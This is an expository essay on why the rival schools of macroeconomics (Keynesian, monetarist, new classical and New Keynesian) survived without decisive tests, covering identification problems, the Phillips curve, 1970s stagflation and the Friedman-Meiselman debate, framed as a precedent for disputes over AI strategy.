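# Rival Schools of Macroeconomics: Why They Survived Without Decisive Tests, and What This Suggests for AI Strategy

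## The four schools and what a decisive test would require

Macroeconomics is the study of whole economies, including their output, inflation and unemployment, and how governments can influence them. It became a separate field after the Great Depression of the 1930s, and its researchers have divided ever since into schools, each with its own account of how the economy works and what policies follow. Most of the debate has been among four schools: the Keynesians, the monetarists, the new classical economists (whose best-known offshoot is real-business-cycle theory) and the New Keynesians. All four have faced contrary evidence, but no single agreed test has shown any of them to be right or wrong. People who advise governments and companies on artificial intelligence have also split into schools, and their advice is no easier to test, so the history of macroeconomics is a useful precedent.

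### The terms of the argument

Economists usually measure output by real gross domestic product, or real GDP. *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a data series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, defines it as the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services that labor and property in the United States produce. Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent and consumer prices rose 2.1 percent.

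Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, governments and foreign buyers. Aggregate supply is what firms are able and willing to produce, given their workers, machines, technology and costs. In the simplest case, a fall in demand lowers both output and prices, while a disruption to supply, such as a jump in the price of oil, lowers output and raises prices. Much of the dispute among the schools is about whether a typical recession comes from a fall in demand or a disruption to supply.

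Governments have two main economic tools. Monetary policy is the central bank's control over interest rates and the supply of money. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (or Fed), mainly uses a target for the federal funds rate. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* describes this as the rate at which banks lend reserves to one another overnight. A lower rate makes borrowing cheaper and so, on most accounts, encourages spending. Fiscal policy is the government's choice of how much to spend and tax.

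The usual list of American recessions comes from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee lets an extreme reading on one of these criteria make up for a weak one on another, so it counted the two-month downturn of early 2020 as a recession.

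### Four accounts of a recession

John Maynard Keynes founded the first school in 1936 with *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, and by the mid-1950s most economists had accepted a version of his theory that his followers had merged with older ideas about markets. From the 1950s Milton Friedman led the monetarists against it. His 1968 address on monetary policy credited the revival of belief in the power of money partly to a re-examination of what had happened to money between 1929 and 1933. In the 1970s Robert Lucas and other new classical economists attacked Keynesian models for assuming that people forecast badly, and in the early 1980s Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott extended that program with real-business-cycle theory. From the late 1970s on, the New Keynesians accepted much of Lucas's criticism and rebuilt the case for active policy in a way that took it into account.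 Counting four schools is a simplification. De Vroey and Malgrange (2011), in *The History of Macroeconomics from Keynes's General Theory to the Present*, give a separate place to models in which markets fail to balance.

Keynesians attribute recessions to a shortfall of spending, often because firms lose confidence and stop investing, and they want the government to fill the gap with its own spending, lower taxes or cheaper credit. Monetarists blame the central bank for letting the money supply shrink or change abruptly, and they want it to keep money growing at a steady rate. New classical economists first blamed monetary surprises, and real-business-cycle theorists then blamed periods of slow productivity growth. Both groups want the government to keep its policy predictable and stop trying to smooth the cycle. *Real Business Cycles* (Chatterjee, 1999) explains the second group's reasoning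 that smoothing the cycle can do more harm than good. New Keynesians hold that a fall in demand causes a recession because firms change their prices only occasionally, and they want the central bank to offset the fall by adjusting interest rates.

The schools' policy advice overlaps more than their theories do. A Keynesian and a New Keynesian will both recommend a rate cut in a slump, so evidence that the cut worked would do little to show which theory is right.

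### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test between the schools would need a policy change unrelated to the state of the economy, a comparison case without that change, and predictions on which the schools differ.

Policy usually responds to the economy. Central banks cut rates when they expect trouble, and legislatures pass stimulus bills in slumps. Economists call such policy endogenous, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the conditions that prompted it. Researchers therefore look for shocks, which are changes that come from outside a model and move its variables. Ramey (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, adds that a shock should be unrelated to other shocks and should be either a surprise or news about the future. If a war leads the government to spend more and the central bank to change rates, the war is the shock and the two policy changes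 are responses to it.

Identification means showing that a measured relation reflects one particular cause, and not some other process that would produce the same data. Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, argue that many of the field's main questions are the same as they were eighty years earlier because identification is so difficult. They point out that the Fed employs hundreds of economists to make its policy respond as closely as possible to events, so its interest rate changes are not random. The usual substitute for a deliberate trial is a natural experiment, an event that changes a policy for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study.

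The comparison case is just as hard to find. The Fed sets one target rate for the whole country, so no group of states goes through the same slump without the cut. Foreign economies differ in too many other ways, and American policy affects them as well. Economists have therefore turned to regional data, asking, for example, whether places that receive more federal spending grow faster. Nakamura and Steinsson, who have done this work, value such estimates for distinguishing between classes of models. But comparing regions removes whatever happens to all of them at once, including any reaction by the Fed, so it does not directly measure how the spending affects the whole country.

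The theories must also make different predictions, preferably stated before the outcome is known. A forecast of this kind is a discriminating prediction. Every school expects output and employment to fall in a recession, so observing those declines doesn't favor any of them. Nakamura and Steinsson offer a better candidate. In real-business-cycle models, an unexpected change in monetary policy affects inflation but not output, whereas in models with sticky prices it affects both. Economists can measure this difference if they can identify the unexpected changes.

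Even a clean result may not apply to other cases. The effect of extra government spending depends on how the central bank responds, how the government pays for it, and perhaps how many workers and factories are idle. If extra spending did little in a boom, a Keynesian can fairly reply that the policy was meant for slumps.

### The rate cuts of 2008

Nakamura and Steinsson use the Great Recession to illustrate the problem. According to the Federal Reserve, it cut its target rate seven times in 2008, from 4.25 percent at the start of the year to a range of 0 to 0.25 percent at the end. Real GDP fell by about 2.5 percent between the last quarter of 2007 and the last quarter of 2008.

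| Quarter of 2008 | Change in the Fed's target rate (percentage points) | Change in real GDP from the previous quarter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2.00 | −0.4 |
| Second | −0.25 | +0.6 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fourth | about −1.9 | −2.2 |

A simple regression finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. The line through these four points has a slope of about 0.66, which means that for each percentage point the Fed cut its rate, output growth in that quarter was about two thirds of a point lower. If this relationship were causal, cutting interest rates would shrink the economy, and the Fed could have softened the recession by leaving rates alone or raising them.

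Hardly any economist believes this, because the Fed was cutting rates in response to a worsening economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Interest Rate Changes* lists the reasons the Fed's rate-setting committee gave for its cut of October 29: consumer spending had softened, business investment and industrial production had weakened, slowdowns abroad were hurting exports, strains in financial markets were likely to reduce spending further, and the outlook for inflation had improved. The fall in home prices, which had damaged the finances of households, firms and banks, was behind much of this. The slope of 0.66 therefore combines the effect of the cuts with the effect of everything that prompted them. Data from more recessions of the same kind would make the slope more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the effect of a rate cut.

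To settle the question, we would need to know how far output would have fallen if the Fed had held its rate at 4.25 percent, which nobody observed. Economists who think the cuts prevented a second Great Depression and economists who think the cuts made hardly any difference can both accept every figure in the table. Fiscal policy raises the same difficulty, since Congress also enacted its stimulus in response to the recession.

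### The size of the record

Researchers might overcome such problems with enough cases, but they have few for the United States. The quarterly GDP series begins in 1947 and covers 319 quarters through the third quarter of 2026. NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists 12 recessions in that time, or 13 counting the contraction that ended in October 1945. Together the 12 lasted 124 months, a little over ten years out of almost eighty. The latest began after the peak of February 2020. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), which surveys the measures that NBER's dating committee follows, showed output still growing in the autumn of 2026, although consumption had been flat for two months.

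Because one quarter's output is usually close to the last one's, 319 quarterly observations provide less information than 319 independent cases would. Researchers also have many influences to allow for. Nakamura and Steinsson mention banking stress, commodity prices, stock market crashes, financial crises abroad, terrorist attacks and even the Y2K computer scare, each of which swayed the Fed on a handful of dates. An equation with ten such influences, each at four quarterly lags, has forty coefficients, which leaves about eight quarters of data for each coefficient. The figures also change. BEA first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent and then revised it to 4.3, a large change for anyone scoring a forecast.

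Usable natural experiments are rarer than recessions. Christina and David Romer searched the Fed's postwar records for times when it set out to reduce inflation at the expense of output, and found seven. Unemployment rose sharply after each one. But Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez showed that the dates fall close to those of oil shocks, and with only seven cases it is hard to tell whether monetary policy or oil caused the rise in unemployment.

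Economists disagree about how discouraging all this is. John Cochrane found in 1994 that none of the popular candidates for the shocks behind business cycles could explain most of the fluctuations, and he suggested that the causes might never be known. Ramey reviewed two more decades of work and concluded that the field had come much closer to an answer. Nakamura and Steinsson are also hopeful, mainly because standards of identification have risen and regional data provide many more observations.

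### Blaming the side assumption

A school could keep its theory even after a prediction plainly failed. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Deriving a prediction from a theory also requires auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other theories, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Anyone who wants to save the theory can give up an assumption instead. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument in 1951 from physics to knowledge in general.

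Macroeconomists often defend a theory by changing a supporting assumption, and not always in bad faith. In real-business-cycle models, a rise in productivity leads people to work more. Several studies have found that firms instead cut jobs for a while, and Nakamura and Steinsson report this as evidence for the New Keynesians. But New Keynesian models can match the finding with the added assumption that the central bank reacts too weakly to gains in productivity. If that assumption proved false, a New Keynesian could look for a different one before doubting that prices are sticky.

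Lucas defended real-business-cycle theory in a similar way. The theory explains the decades after the Second World War much better than it explains the 1930s. As Chatterjee recounts, Lucas suggested that it is a good guide to periods in which the central bank does its job well and a poor guide to other periods. With that condition added, the Depression no longer counts against the theory. The condition is a discovery rather than an excuse only if a central bank's performance can be judged independently of how well the theory fits.

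## The Keynesian case and the inflation of the 1970s

Many economists before 1936 believed that a market economy returns to full employment by itself. They thought that if people saved more, interest rates would fall and firms would borrow the extra savings to invest. If workers were idle, wages would fall until firms wanted to hire them. Keynes argued that neither process was reliable.

### Why spending can settle too low

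Keynes's argument in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* starts from the observation that households spend only part of any rise in their income. So if firms hire more workers to produce more, households will not buy all of the extra output. In an economy with no government or foreign trade, firms must buy the rest themselves, as investment in buildings, machines and inventories. But firms decide how much to invest based on the profit they expect and the interest they must pay, and nothing ensures that they will invest the amount required for full employment.

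Suppose households spend 100 plus three quarters of their income, firms invest 150, and full employment would produce an output of 1,200. At that output households would buy 1,000 and firms 150, leaving 50 unsold. Firms cut production, which lowers incomes and therefore consumption. The fall stops at an output of 1,000, where households buy 850 and firms 150. Firms now sell everything they make and have no reason to hire, although output is a sixth below its full-employment level. Keynes thought economies could stay in this condition for a considerable time, with no marked tendency either to recover or to collapse.

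Keynes devoted a chapter to arguing that unemployment would not dependably fall if idle workers accepted lower wages. A single firm that cuts wages gains, because most of its customers work elsewhere. When all firms cut wages, they also cut their customers' incomes, and prices fall along with costs. People who expect further cuts put off spending. Keynes reckoned that an expected 2 percent fall in wages over the coming year would deter investment about as much as a two-point rise in interest rates. Falling prices also make existing debts harder to repay. He did allow that lower wages could help in one way, by reducing interest rates. When wages and prices fall, people need less cash for their daily business, so interest rates fall if the quantity of money stays the same. But a central bank can get the same result by creating money, without the strikes and bankruptcies. Keynes's argument therefore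 does not depend on wages being rigid, though many of his followers taught it that way.

### The multiplier

In the example, a shortfall of 50 in spending reduced output by 200. The ratio of the two is the multiplier, an idea that Keynes took from Richard Kahn's work of 1931. Suppose the government spends an extra $100 on a road, and people spend 75 cents of each extra dollar they receive. Economists call this share the marginal propensity to consume, or MPC. The road builders earn $100 and spend $75, the people who receive the $75 spend $56.25, and so on. The total rise in output is $100 times

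1 + MPC + MPC² + MPC³ + … = 1 / (1 − MPC)

With an MPC of 0.75 the multiplier is 4, so the road adds $400 to output.

Taxes and imports make the multiplier smaller. If the government takes 25 percent of each extra dollar in tax, households keep 75 cents and spend about 56. If 10 cents of each extra dollar of income is spent on imports, only about 46 cents becomes income for someone else in the country. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.4625), or about 1.9. Keynes made similar adjustments. He thought the multiplier would be near 5 in a closed economy where people spend 80 percent of extra income, and perhaps 2 or 3 in a country that trades a lot and pays unemployment relief out of borrowing.

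Keynes warned against applying the multiplier mechanically. If the multiplier is 4 and the government hires 100,000 people, total employment may rise by less than 400,000, because the government's borrowing may raise interest rates and its program may unsettle business confidence. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test. A small measured effect could mean that the theory is wrong or that the offsets were large.

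### The Phillips curve

*The General Theory* gave no numerical relation between unemployment and inflation, and critics noticed this immediately. DeLong (1997), in *America's Peacetime Inflation*, quotes the economist Jacob Viner's warning that in a world run on Keynes's ideas, money printing would have to keep ahead of the unions' wage claims.

Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, filled the gap for wages, using British data. He sorted the years from 1861 to 1913 into six groups by their unemployment rate, averaged each group so that booms and slumps would roughly cancel, and fitted a curve to the averages:

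wage growth = 9.638 × (unemployment)^(−1.394) − 0.900, both in percent

Phillips's equation gives wage growth of about 2.8 percent a year at 2 percent unemployment and none at 5½ percent. He concluded that if productivity grew by 2 percent a year, prices would be stable with unemployment a little under 2½ percent.

Phillips then compared the curve with years he had not used to fit it. Once he allowed for a seven-month delay, six of the years from 1948 to 1957 lay almost exactly on it. The clearest exceptions were 1951 and 1952. After import prices rose 26.5 percent in 1950 and 23.3 percent in 1951, wages grew 10.5 percent in 1951, twice the rate on the curve. His opening hypothesis had already excluded years when import prices rose very fast; in his worked example the threshold was about 13 percent a year.

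Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, tried the same thing on American data and found a less regular pattern. Wages had risen in the 1930s despite mass unemployment, and the postwar relation lay higher than the one before the Depression. They converted the postwar relation into one between unemployment and inflation, which they called a menu. Stable prices would require about 5½ percent unemployment, and 3 percent unemployment would bring inflation of about 4½ percent. They called these figures guesses that held only for the next few years, because policy might shift the curve. Low demand might lower people's expectations of inflation and improve the menu, or it might leave workers unemployable and worsen it.

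Historians disagree about how readers took Samuelson and Solow's paper. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, argues that nobody in the 1960s read it as a case for inflation. Hall and Hart (2012), in *The Samuelson-Solow Phillips curve and the great inflation*, grant that Samuelson and Solow saw the curve could shift, but think the paper helped create the conditions for inflation anyway. The evidence on policymakers is clearer. Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, read the reports of the president's Council of Economic Advisers and the minutes of the Fed, and found that by the later 1960s the Council believed in a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, though the Fed's chairman, William McChesney Martin, did not. In the chapter *Price Stability in a High Employment Economy*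 (1969), the Council plotted inflation against unemployment for the years since the mid-1950s. Prices had risen by 3.1 to 4.1 percent in years with unemployment around 4 percent, and by less than 2 percent in years with unemployment above 5 percent. On this view, society had to decide how much inflation to accept.

### The large models and the tax cut of 1964

The multiplier and the Phillips curve became parts of much larger models. Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger published one with about twenty equations in 1955, and the Brookings Institution sponsored one in the 1960s with well over a hundred. A typical model had equations for consumption, investment, imports, tax receipts and the demand for money. Another set of equations made wages depend on unemployment and set prices as a markup over labor costs. King and Watson (1994) describe how researchers also added dynamics to study the trade-off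 in both the short run and the long run.

Economists estimated most of the equations from past data and solved them together. To judge a tax cut, they ran the model with and without it and compared the results, since the historical record contains only one of the two cases. The comparison was valid only if households and firms kept behaving as they had before the policy changed, an assumption that Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent later attacked.

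Keynesians' favorite success was the tax cut that President Kennedy proposed in 1962 and Congress passed in early 1964. Herbert Stein, who later chaired the Council under President Nixon, called it the Oscar on the Council's shelf. According to *The Kennedy Tax Cut of 1964*, economists expected it to lower taxes by $11 billion by 1965, about 1.5 percent of GDP. Households spend only part of a tax cut, so after the leaks described above, each dollar would add about $1.40 to output, and the whole cut would add roughly 2 percent of GDP. Unemployment fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 4.5 percent in 1965, and consumer prices rose only 1.2 percent a year between early 1961 and early 1965.

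The evidence for giving that credit is weaker than it looks. Unemployment had been falling since 1961, and military spending on Vietnam began to rise in the second half of 1965. Martin Prachowny, who quotes Stein in *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, argues that the planning was haphazard and the projections did not agree with one another. The boom was consistent with the theory, but economists needed the models to estimate how much of it came from the tax cut.

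In June 1968 Congress enacted a temporary 10 percent income tax surcharge to slow inflation. Romer and Romer report that the Fed's rate-setting committee expected growth to slow, inflation to ease gradually and unemployment to barely rise. Consumers kept spending, and inflation rose from 4.2 percent in 1968 to 5.5 percent in 1969. Monetarists pointed out that the money supply had kept growing quickly and said that money had mattered more than taxes. Keynesians answered that people had paid the tax partly out of savings because it was temporary. Theories of consumption from the 1950s supported this answer, since they implied that households change their spending little when their income changes temporarily. Keynesian forecasters could have applied those theories before the surcharge, but most of them did not.

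### Stagflation

Stagflation is high inflation together with high unemployment and weak growth. The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages.

| Year | Unemployment (percent) | Rise in consumer prices (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 1973 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1978 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
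| 1982 | 9.7 | 6.2 |

The first two rows look like a move along the curve, though inflation in 1969 was already more than a percentage point above Samuelson and Solow's menu. A fixed curve could not fit 1971 or 1975. The menu implied about stable prices in 1971, when they rose 4.4 percent, and stable or falling prices in 1975, when they rose 9.1 percent.

Inflation became a problem before the oil embargo of October 1973. In 1962 the Council had set 4 percent unemployment as a reasonable target, and inflation appeared in the middle of the decade as the economy approached that rate. Romer and Romer found that the Council blamed food and commodity prices in 1965, and the speed of the expansion and other special factors in 1966. Each time it expected the inflation to pass, but it persisted.

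### The repairs

Keynesians made two changes to the curve, which in its new form was roughly

inflation = a × expected inflation − b × (unemployment − normal unemployment) + supply shocks

Expected inflation belongs in the equation because workers and firms bargain with future prices in mind. If everyone expects prices to rise 5 percent, wage settlements will make some allowance for that. The size of *a* determines whether there is a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose *b* is 0.5. If *a* is also 0.5, holding unemployment one point below normal raises inflation by half a point at first and by a full point once expectations catch up, where it stays. If *a* is 1 and people expect last year's inflation to continue, inflation rises by another half point every year, and the trade-off disappears in the long run.

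Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that *a* was 1. Solow and other Keynesians estimated it from the data of the time and got figures well below 1, which allowed a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Estimates that included the 1970s came out close to 1, and most Keynesians accepted the result. I count this repair as earned because Friedman and Phelps had stated it before the evidence arrived. But they deserve the credit for the prediction, and the Keynesians adopted it after their own estimates had failed.

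The normal rate of unemployment was a weaker point, because nobody can observe it. Romer and Romer show how the official estimates changed. In 1970 the Council put the rate at 3.8 percent and expected that three years of output about 2 percent below potential would lower inflation by about three percentage points. When inflation persisted, Arthur Burns, the Fed's new chairman, concluded in 1971 that unemployment no longer restrained wages much. By 1977 the Council estimated the normal rate at 4.9 percent and thought it might be as high as 5.5. It based the rise to 4.9 on changes in the makeup of the labor force, which anyone could check, but admitted that the reasons for going higher were hard to quantify. An economist who infers the normal rate from inflation can explain almost any rise in inflation by raising the estimate.

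The other change was the supply shock. Blinder and Rudd (2008), in *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, attribute the inflation peaks of 1973–74 and 1978–80 mainly to food and energy prices and, in the earlier case, to the end of Nixon's wage and price controls. In their simulation, a permanent 35 percent rise in energy prices over two quarters raises overall inflation by about six points, but this effect quickly recedes. Inflation excluding food and energy rises less and fades slowly. This pattern fits the fall in inflation after 1974. But Blinder and Rudd note that, even without the two peaks, inflation would have drifted up from under 2 percent in 1964 to about 6 percent in 1976. Higher energy prices alone also can't account for such deep recessions, so they rely on the fall in demand that those prices caused, which is a Keynesian mechanism.

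Barsky and Kilian (2000), in *A Monetary Explanation of the Great Stagflation of the 1970s*, dispute the whole account. Prices of other industrial commodities surged before oil did in 1973–74, which suggests to them that monetary expansion was already raising prices. If Barsky and Kilian are right, the oil price was partly endogenous, and the supply-shock term in the equation includes some of the effect of monetary policy. Blinder and Rudd reject the monetary explanation.

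The supply-shock exception was not an ad hoc response to the 1970s, because Phillips had included it in his 1958 hypothesis and economists can measure oil and food prices without looking at the overall inflation rate. The Council's excuses of 1965 and 1966 were closer to ad hoc, because the special factors it cited were small and the inflation outlasted them. The oil price rise of 2002 to 2008 created a new difficulty because it had far less effect than the shocks of the 1970s, and Blinder and Rudd have to appeal to changes in the economy to explain the difference.

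Keynesians therefore dropped the lasting trade-off, the 4 percent target and much of their confidence in fine adjustments to taxes. They kept the claims that too little spending can cause a recession, that wages and prices adjust slowly, and that lower unemployment raises inflation for a time. The 1970s were a poor test of the first claim, Keynes's main one. Samuelson felt that events had borne him out. *Paul Samuelson and Monetary Analysis* (Nelson 2005) quotes him saying in 1978 that he had warned for 25 years that the American economy could not combine stable prices with full employment. He had been cautious, but his warning that the curve might shift in either direction did not tell policymakers which way it would go.

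In 1960, Samuelson and Solow had also described an experiment that might separate theories of inflation. The government would deliberately hold down demand. If inflation fell quickly with few jobs lost, excess demand had been the cause. If it took considerable unemployment to bring inflation down, the cause was the power of unions and firms to push up wages and prices. After 1979 the Fed, under Paul Volcker, did something close to this. Inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 6.2 percent in 1982, and unemployment rose from 7.1 to 9.7 percent. By the 1960 criterion, so large a rise in unemployment favors the explanation based on unions and firms. But an economist who has added expectations to the Phillips curve can explain the same rise as the result of bringing down inflation that people had come to expect.

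## The monetarist case and the instability of velocity

Monetarists blamed the inflation of the 1970s on the Federal Reserve, which in their view had let the money supply grow too fast for years. Their case starts from the equation of exchange:

MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the stock of money, V is velocity, P is the price level and Y is real output. PY is a year's total spending on output, and velocity is defined as that total divided by M, so the equation is true by definition and no evidence could contradict it. It becomes a theory, the quantity theory of money, only with the added claim that velocity is predictable. If velocity is predictable, a central bank that controls the stock of money can predict and control total spending.

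Over a year, the growth rates of money and velocity roughly add up to the growth rate of spending. If money grows 10 percent and velocity does not change, spending grows 10 percent. If velocity instead falls 6 percent, spending grows about 4 percent (3.4 percent exactly). If output grows 3 percent in both cases, prices rise about 7 percent in the first and about 1 percent in the second, so a forecaster who expected steady velocity would overestimate inflation by about six percentage points.

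Bordo (2026), in *The Future of Monetarism after Milton Friedman*, explains that Friedman's 1956 version of the quantity theory of money rests on a stable demand for money, meaning that the amount people want to hold depends in a steady way on a few things, such as their wealth, their long-run income and the returns on other assets. Velocity can therefore move, but only in ways that these influences explain. Friedman and his colleagues found that a change in money affected output after one or two quarters and reached prices fully after six to eight quarters.

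### The Great Depression as evidence

Friedman and Anna Schwartz presented their main evidence in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). They looked for natural experiments under monetary arrangements as different as the gold standard and the Federal Reserve. The most important episode was the contraction of 1929 to 1933. In four waves of panic, depositors withdrew cash and banks failed or cut their lending, which destroyed deposits, the largest part of the money supply. Friedman and Schwartz argued that the Fed could have stopped this by lending to the banks, as its founders had intended, but did not.

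The US money stock fell by a third during the Great Contraction of 1929–33. Keynes and most of his contemporaries thought the Fed had tried hard to expand credit and failed, and they concluded that monetary policy was weak. Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, drew the opposite lesson and called the contraction "tragic testimony to the power of monetary policy."

A slump can also shrink the money supply, because borrowers who lose their incomes default and bring down their banks. Peter Temin argued in 1976 that a fall in spending came first, and pointed out that short-term interest rates fell when a shortage of money should have raised them. Friedman had already argued in 1968 that slower money growth raises interest rates only at first, and that rates later fall because incomes and prices drop and people want fewer loans. By this argument, the low rates of the early 1930s were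 a sign that money had been tight. Both accounts can therefore explain the low rates, so the dispute depends on timing and on why the banks failed.

Total spending dropped by about 45 percent between 1929 and 1933 while the money stock fell by one-third, so velocity also fell, by nearly a fifth. Monetarists can attribute this to lower interest rates and the fear that the panics caused. Keynesians can answer that Keynes himself described how frightened people hoard cash.

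### The natural rate and the steady rule

Friedman's 1968 address also contains the argument that later forced Keynesians to give up the idea of a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. He defined the natural rate of unemployment as the rate at which real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grow at their normal pace. This rate can change, since it depends on such things as minimum wage laws, unions and the cost of finding out about vacancies.

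Suppose prices have been stable and the Fed speeds up money growth to push unemployment below the natural rate. Spending rises, and firms' selling prices rise faster than wages. Labor becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more. Workers accept the jobs because they still judge wage offers by the old prices. Once they notice that living costs have risen, they demand higher pay, real wages recover, and unemployment goes back up even though money is still growing at the faster rate. To keep unemployment down, the Fed would have to speed up money growth again and again. Friedman guessed that the first effects last two to five years and that full adjustment takes a couple of decades. A government facing an election might still find this temporary trade-off worth using. A claim about what happens after twenty years is also hard to test.

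Friedman concluded that the Fed should not aim at an unemployment rate, since nobody can measure the natural rate accurately. He also thought it should not try to smooth every fluctuation. Its actions take six to fifteen months to affect the economy, and because it judges them by current conditions, it tends to go too far. In 1966, he said, the Fed tightened too late and too hard, then reversed course and overshot the other way. He wanted it to announce a steady growth rate for money, 3 to 5 percent a year for currency plus commercial bank deposits, and keep to it. If output grows 3 percent and velocity falls 1 percent, for example, money growth of 4 percent keeps prices stable.

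### Money against autonomous spending

In 1963 Friedman and David Meiselman set up a direct contest with the Keynesians. Tavlas (2024), in *The Long and Unfinished Road to Friedman and Meiselman's The Relative Stability*, describes the design. Friedman and Meiselman estimated two simple equations on American data for 1897 to 1958:

consumption = a + b × money

consumption = c + d × autonomous spending

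Autonomous spending is spending that does not depend on current income, such as the fixed investment of 150 in the Keynesian example above. The first equation represents a stable velocity and the second a stable multiplier. Friedman and Meiselman used consumption instead of total income because total income includes autonomous spending, which would have given the second equation an unfair advantage.

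Friedman and Meiselman found that money accounted for 97 percent of the variation in consumption, and autonomous spending for 57 percent. In the quarterly data after 1945, the figures were 97 and 26 percent. When they put both variables into one equation, the coefficient on autonomous spending was negative in all thirteen cases. They called the simple Keynesian model "almost completely useless as a description of stable empirical relationships." The main exception was the 1930s.

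Friedman and Meiselman defined autonomous spending as net private investment plus the government deficit plus exports minus imports. Donald Hester objected in 1964 that the deficit depends on income. If a wave of private spending raises incomes by $100 billion and the government collects a quarter of that in tax, the deficit shrinks by $25 billion. Friedman and Meiselman's measure of autonomous spending then falls while consumption rises, which lowers the correlation between the two even if the Keynesian theory is right. Imports, which they subtracted, also rise with income.

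Hester recalculated the correlations with other definitions. A correlation of 1 means two series have a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. The table gives some of his results, as reproduced in Whitmore's 1969 thesis, *Empirical Testing of the Friedman-Meiselman Hypothesis*.

| Period | Money | Friedman and Meiselman's autonomous spending | Government purchases replace the deficit | As before, with gross investment and without subtracting imports |
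|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–39 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1939–48 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1948–57 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1929–58 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With the new definitions, most of money's lead disappears in the last two rows, though money stays ahead everywhere except the 1930s. Friedman and Meiselman answered that a government can decide how much to borrow and let its spending follow its tax receipts, which makes the deficit autonomous even though taxes are not. They also said Hester's results differed mainly because he used a shorter period.

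In 1965, Albert Ando and Franco Modigliani objected to including the Second World War in the data, because rationing and patriotic saving held down consumption while the government ran enormous deficits. When they dropped 1942 to 1946 from the data for 1929 to 1958, the share of variation explained by autonomous spending rose from 49 to 92 percent, while money's share rose from 94 to 98 percent. Friedman and Meiselman replied that they had relied on shorter periods, but as Whitmore points out, the two periods with the weakest results for autonomous spending both include the war. Ando and Modigliani had a good reason for excluding those years, since rationing is well documented, but doing so also removed the largest change in government spending in the sample, which is the kind of change a test of fiscal policy most needs.

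In the same year Michael DePrano and Thomas Mayer tried other definitions of autonomous spending. Their preferred one left out inventories, which can pile up or run down as sales change, and purchases by state and local governments. Like the other critics, they found a closer link between autonomous spending and consumption than Friedman and Meiselman had.

Friedman and Meiselman used a statistical criterion to decide which items were autonomous. An item qualified if adding it to the other autonomous items produced a total that followed consumption more closely than either part did alone. Whitmore shows that they applied this criterion inconsistently and that it gave no clear answer for the government budget, where they settled for the treatment they considered "the least bad." They similarly chose their measure of money by how closely it followed income, which favored money because they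 then judged the contest by closeness of fit.

Even with an agreed definition, the contest could not have established what caused what. Deficits are partly a response to the state of the economy, as the rate cuts of 2008 were, so they can look ineffective even when they work. Money can look more effective than it is, because if the Fed keeps interest rates steady by supplying whatever money banks need, money will rise with spending without having caused it. Ando and Modigliani made a version of this point, arguing that the quantity of money depends partly on how much banks choose to lend.

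Later studies did not settle the debate. *A chronological survey of the Friedman–Meiselman / Andersen–Jordan single equation debate* (Bias 2014) follows it through two dozen papers. In 1968, Leonall Andersen and Jerry Jordan of the St. Louis Fed used changes instead of levels, allowed for delays, and again found that money mattered and fiscal policy did not. William Silber's 1971 paper on "Democratic" and "Republican" versions of the equation showed that fiscal policy had significant effects in the data for the 1960s but not in other periods. Tavlas reports that William Poole and Elinda Kornblith tested the original equations on the years from 1959 to 1970 and found that neither simple theory explained business cycles adequately.

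The dispute did change Keynesian practice. The builders of a large model for the Fed and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave money more ways to affect spending, partly in response to Friedman and Meiselman, and their estimates of money's effects were much larger than those of earlier models.

### The trial of money targets

In the late 1970s, Congress began requiring the Fed to report targets for money growth. In October 1979 the Fed, under Paul Volcker, set out to slow money growth by limiting bank reserves, and it let interest rates move much more freely. After a deep recession, consumer price inflation was down to 3.2 percent by 1983.

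Monetarists count this as their greatest success. Hetzel (2025), in *Making Milton Friedman's Monetarism Relevant Again*, says it showed that inflation is a monetary phenomenon. But Keynesians also expect very high interest rates to reduce demand and inflation. Milton Friedman did not accept the trial as a test of his rule, because money growth had become more erratic. His objection was fair, but it meant that monetarists could take credit for the fall in inflation without accepting blame for the policy's faults.

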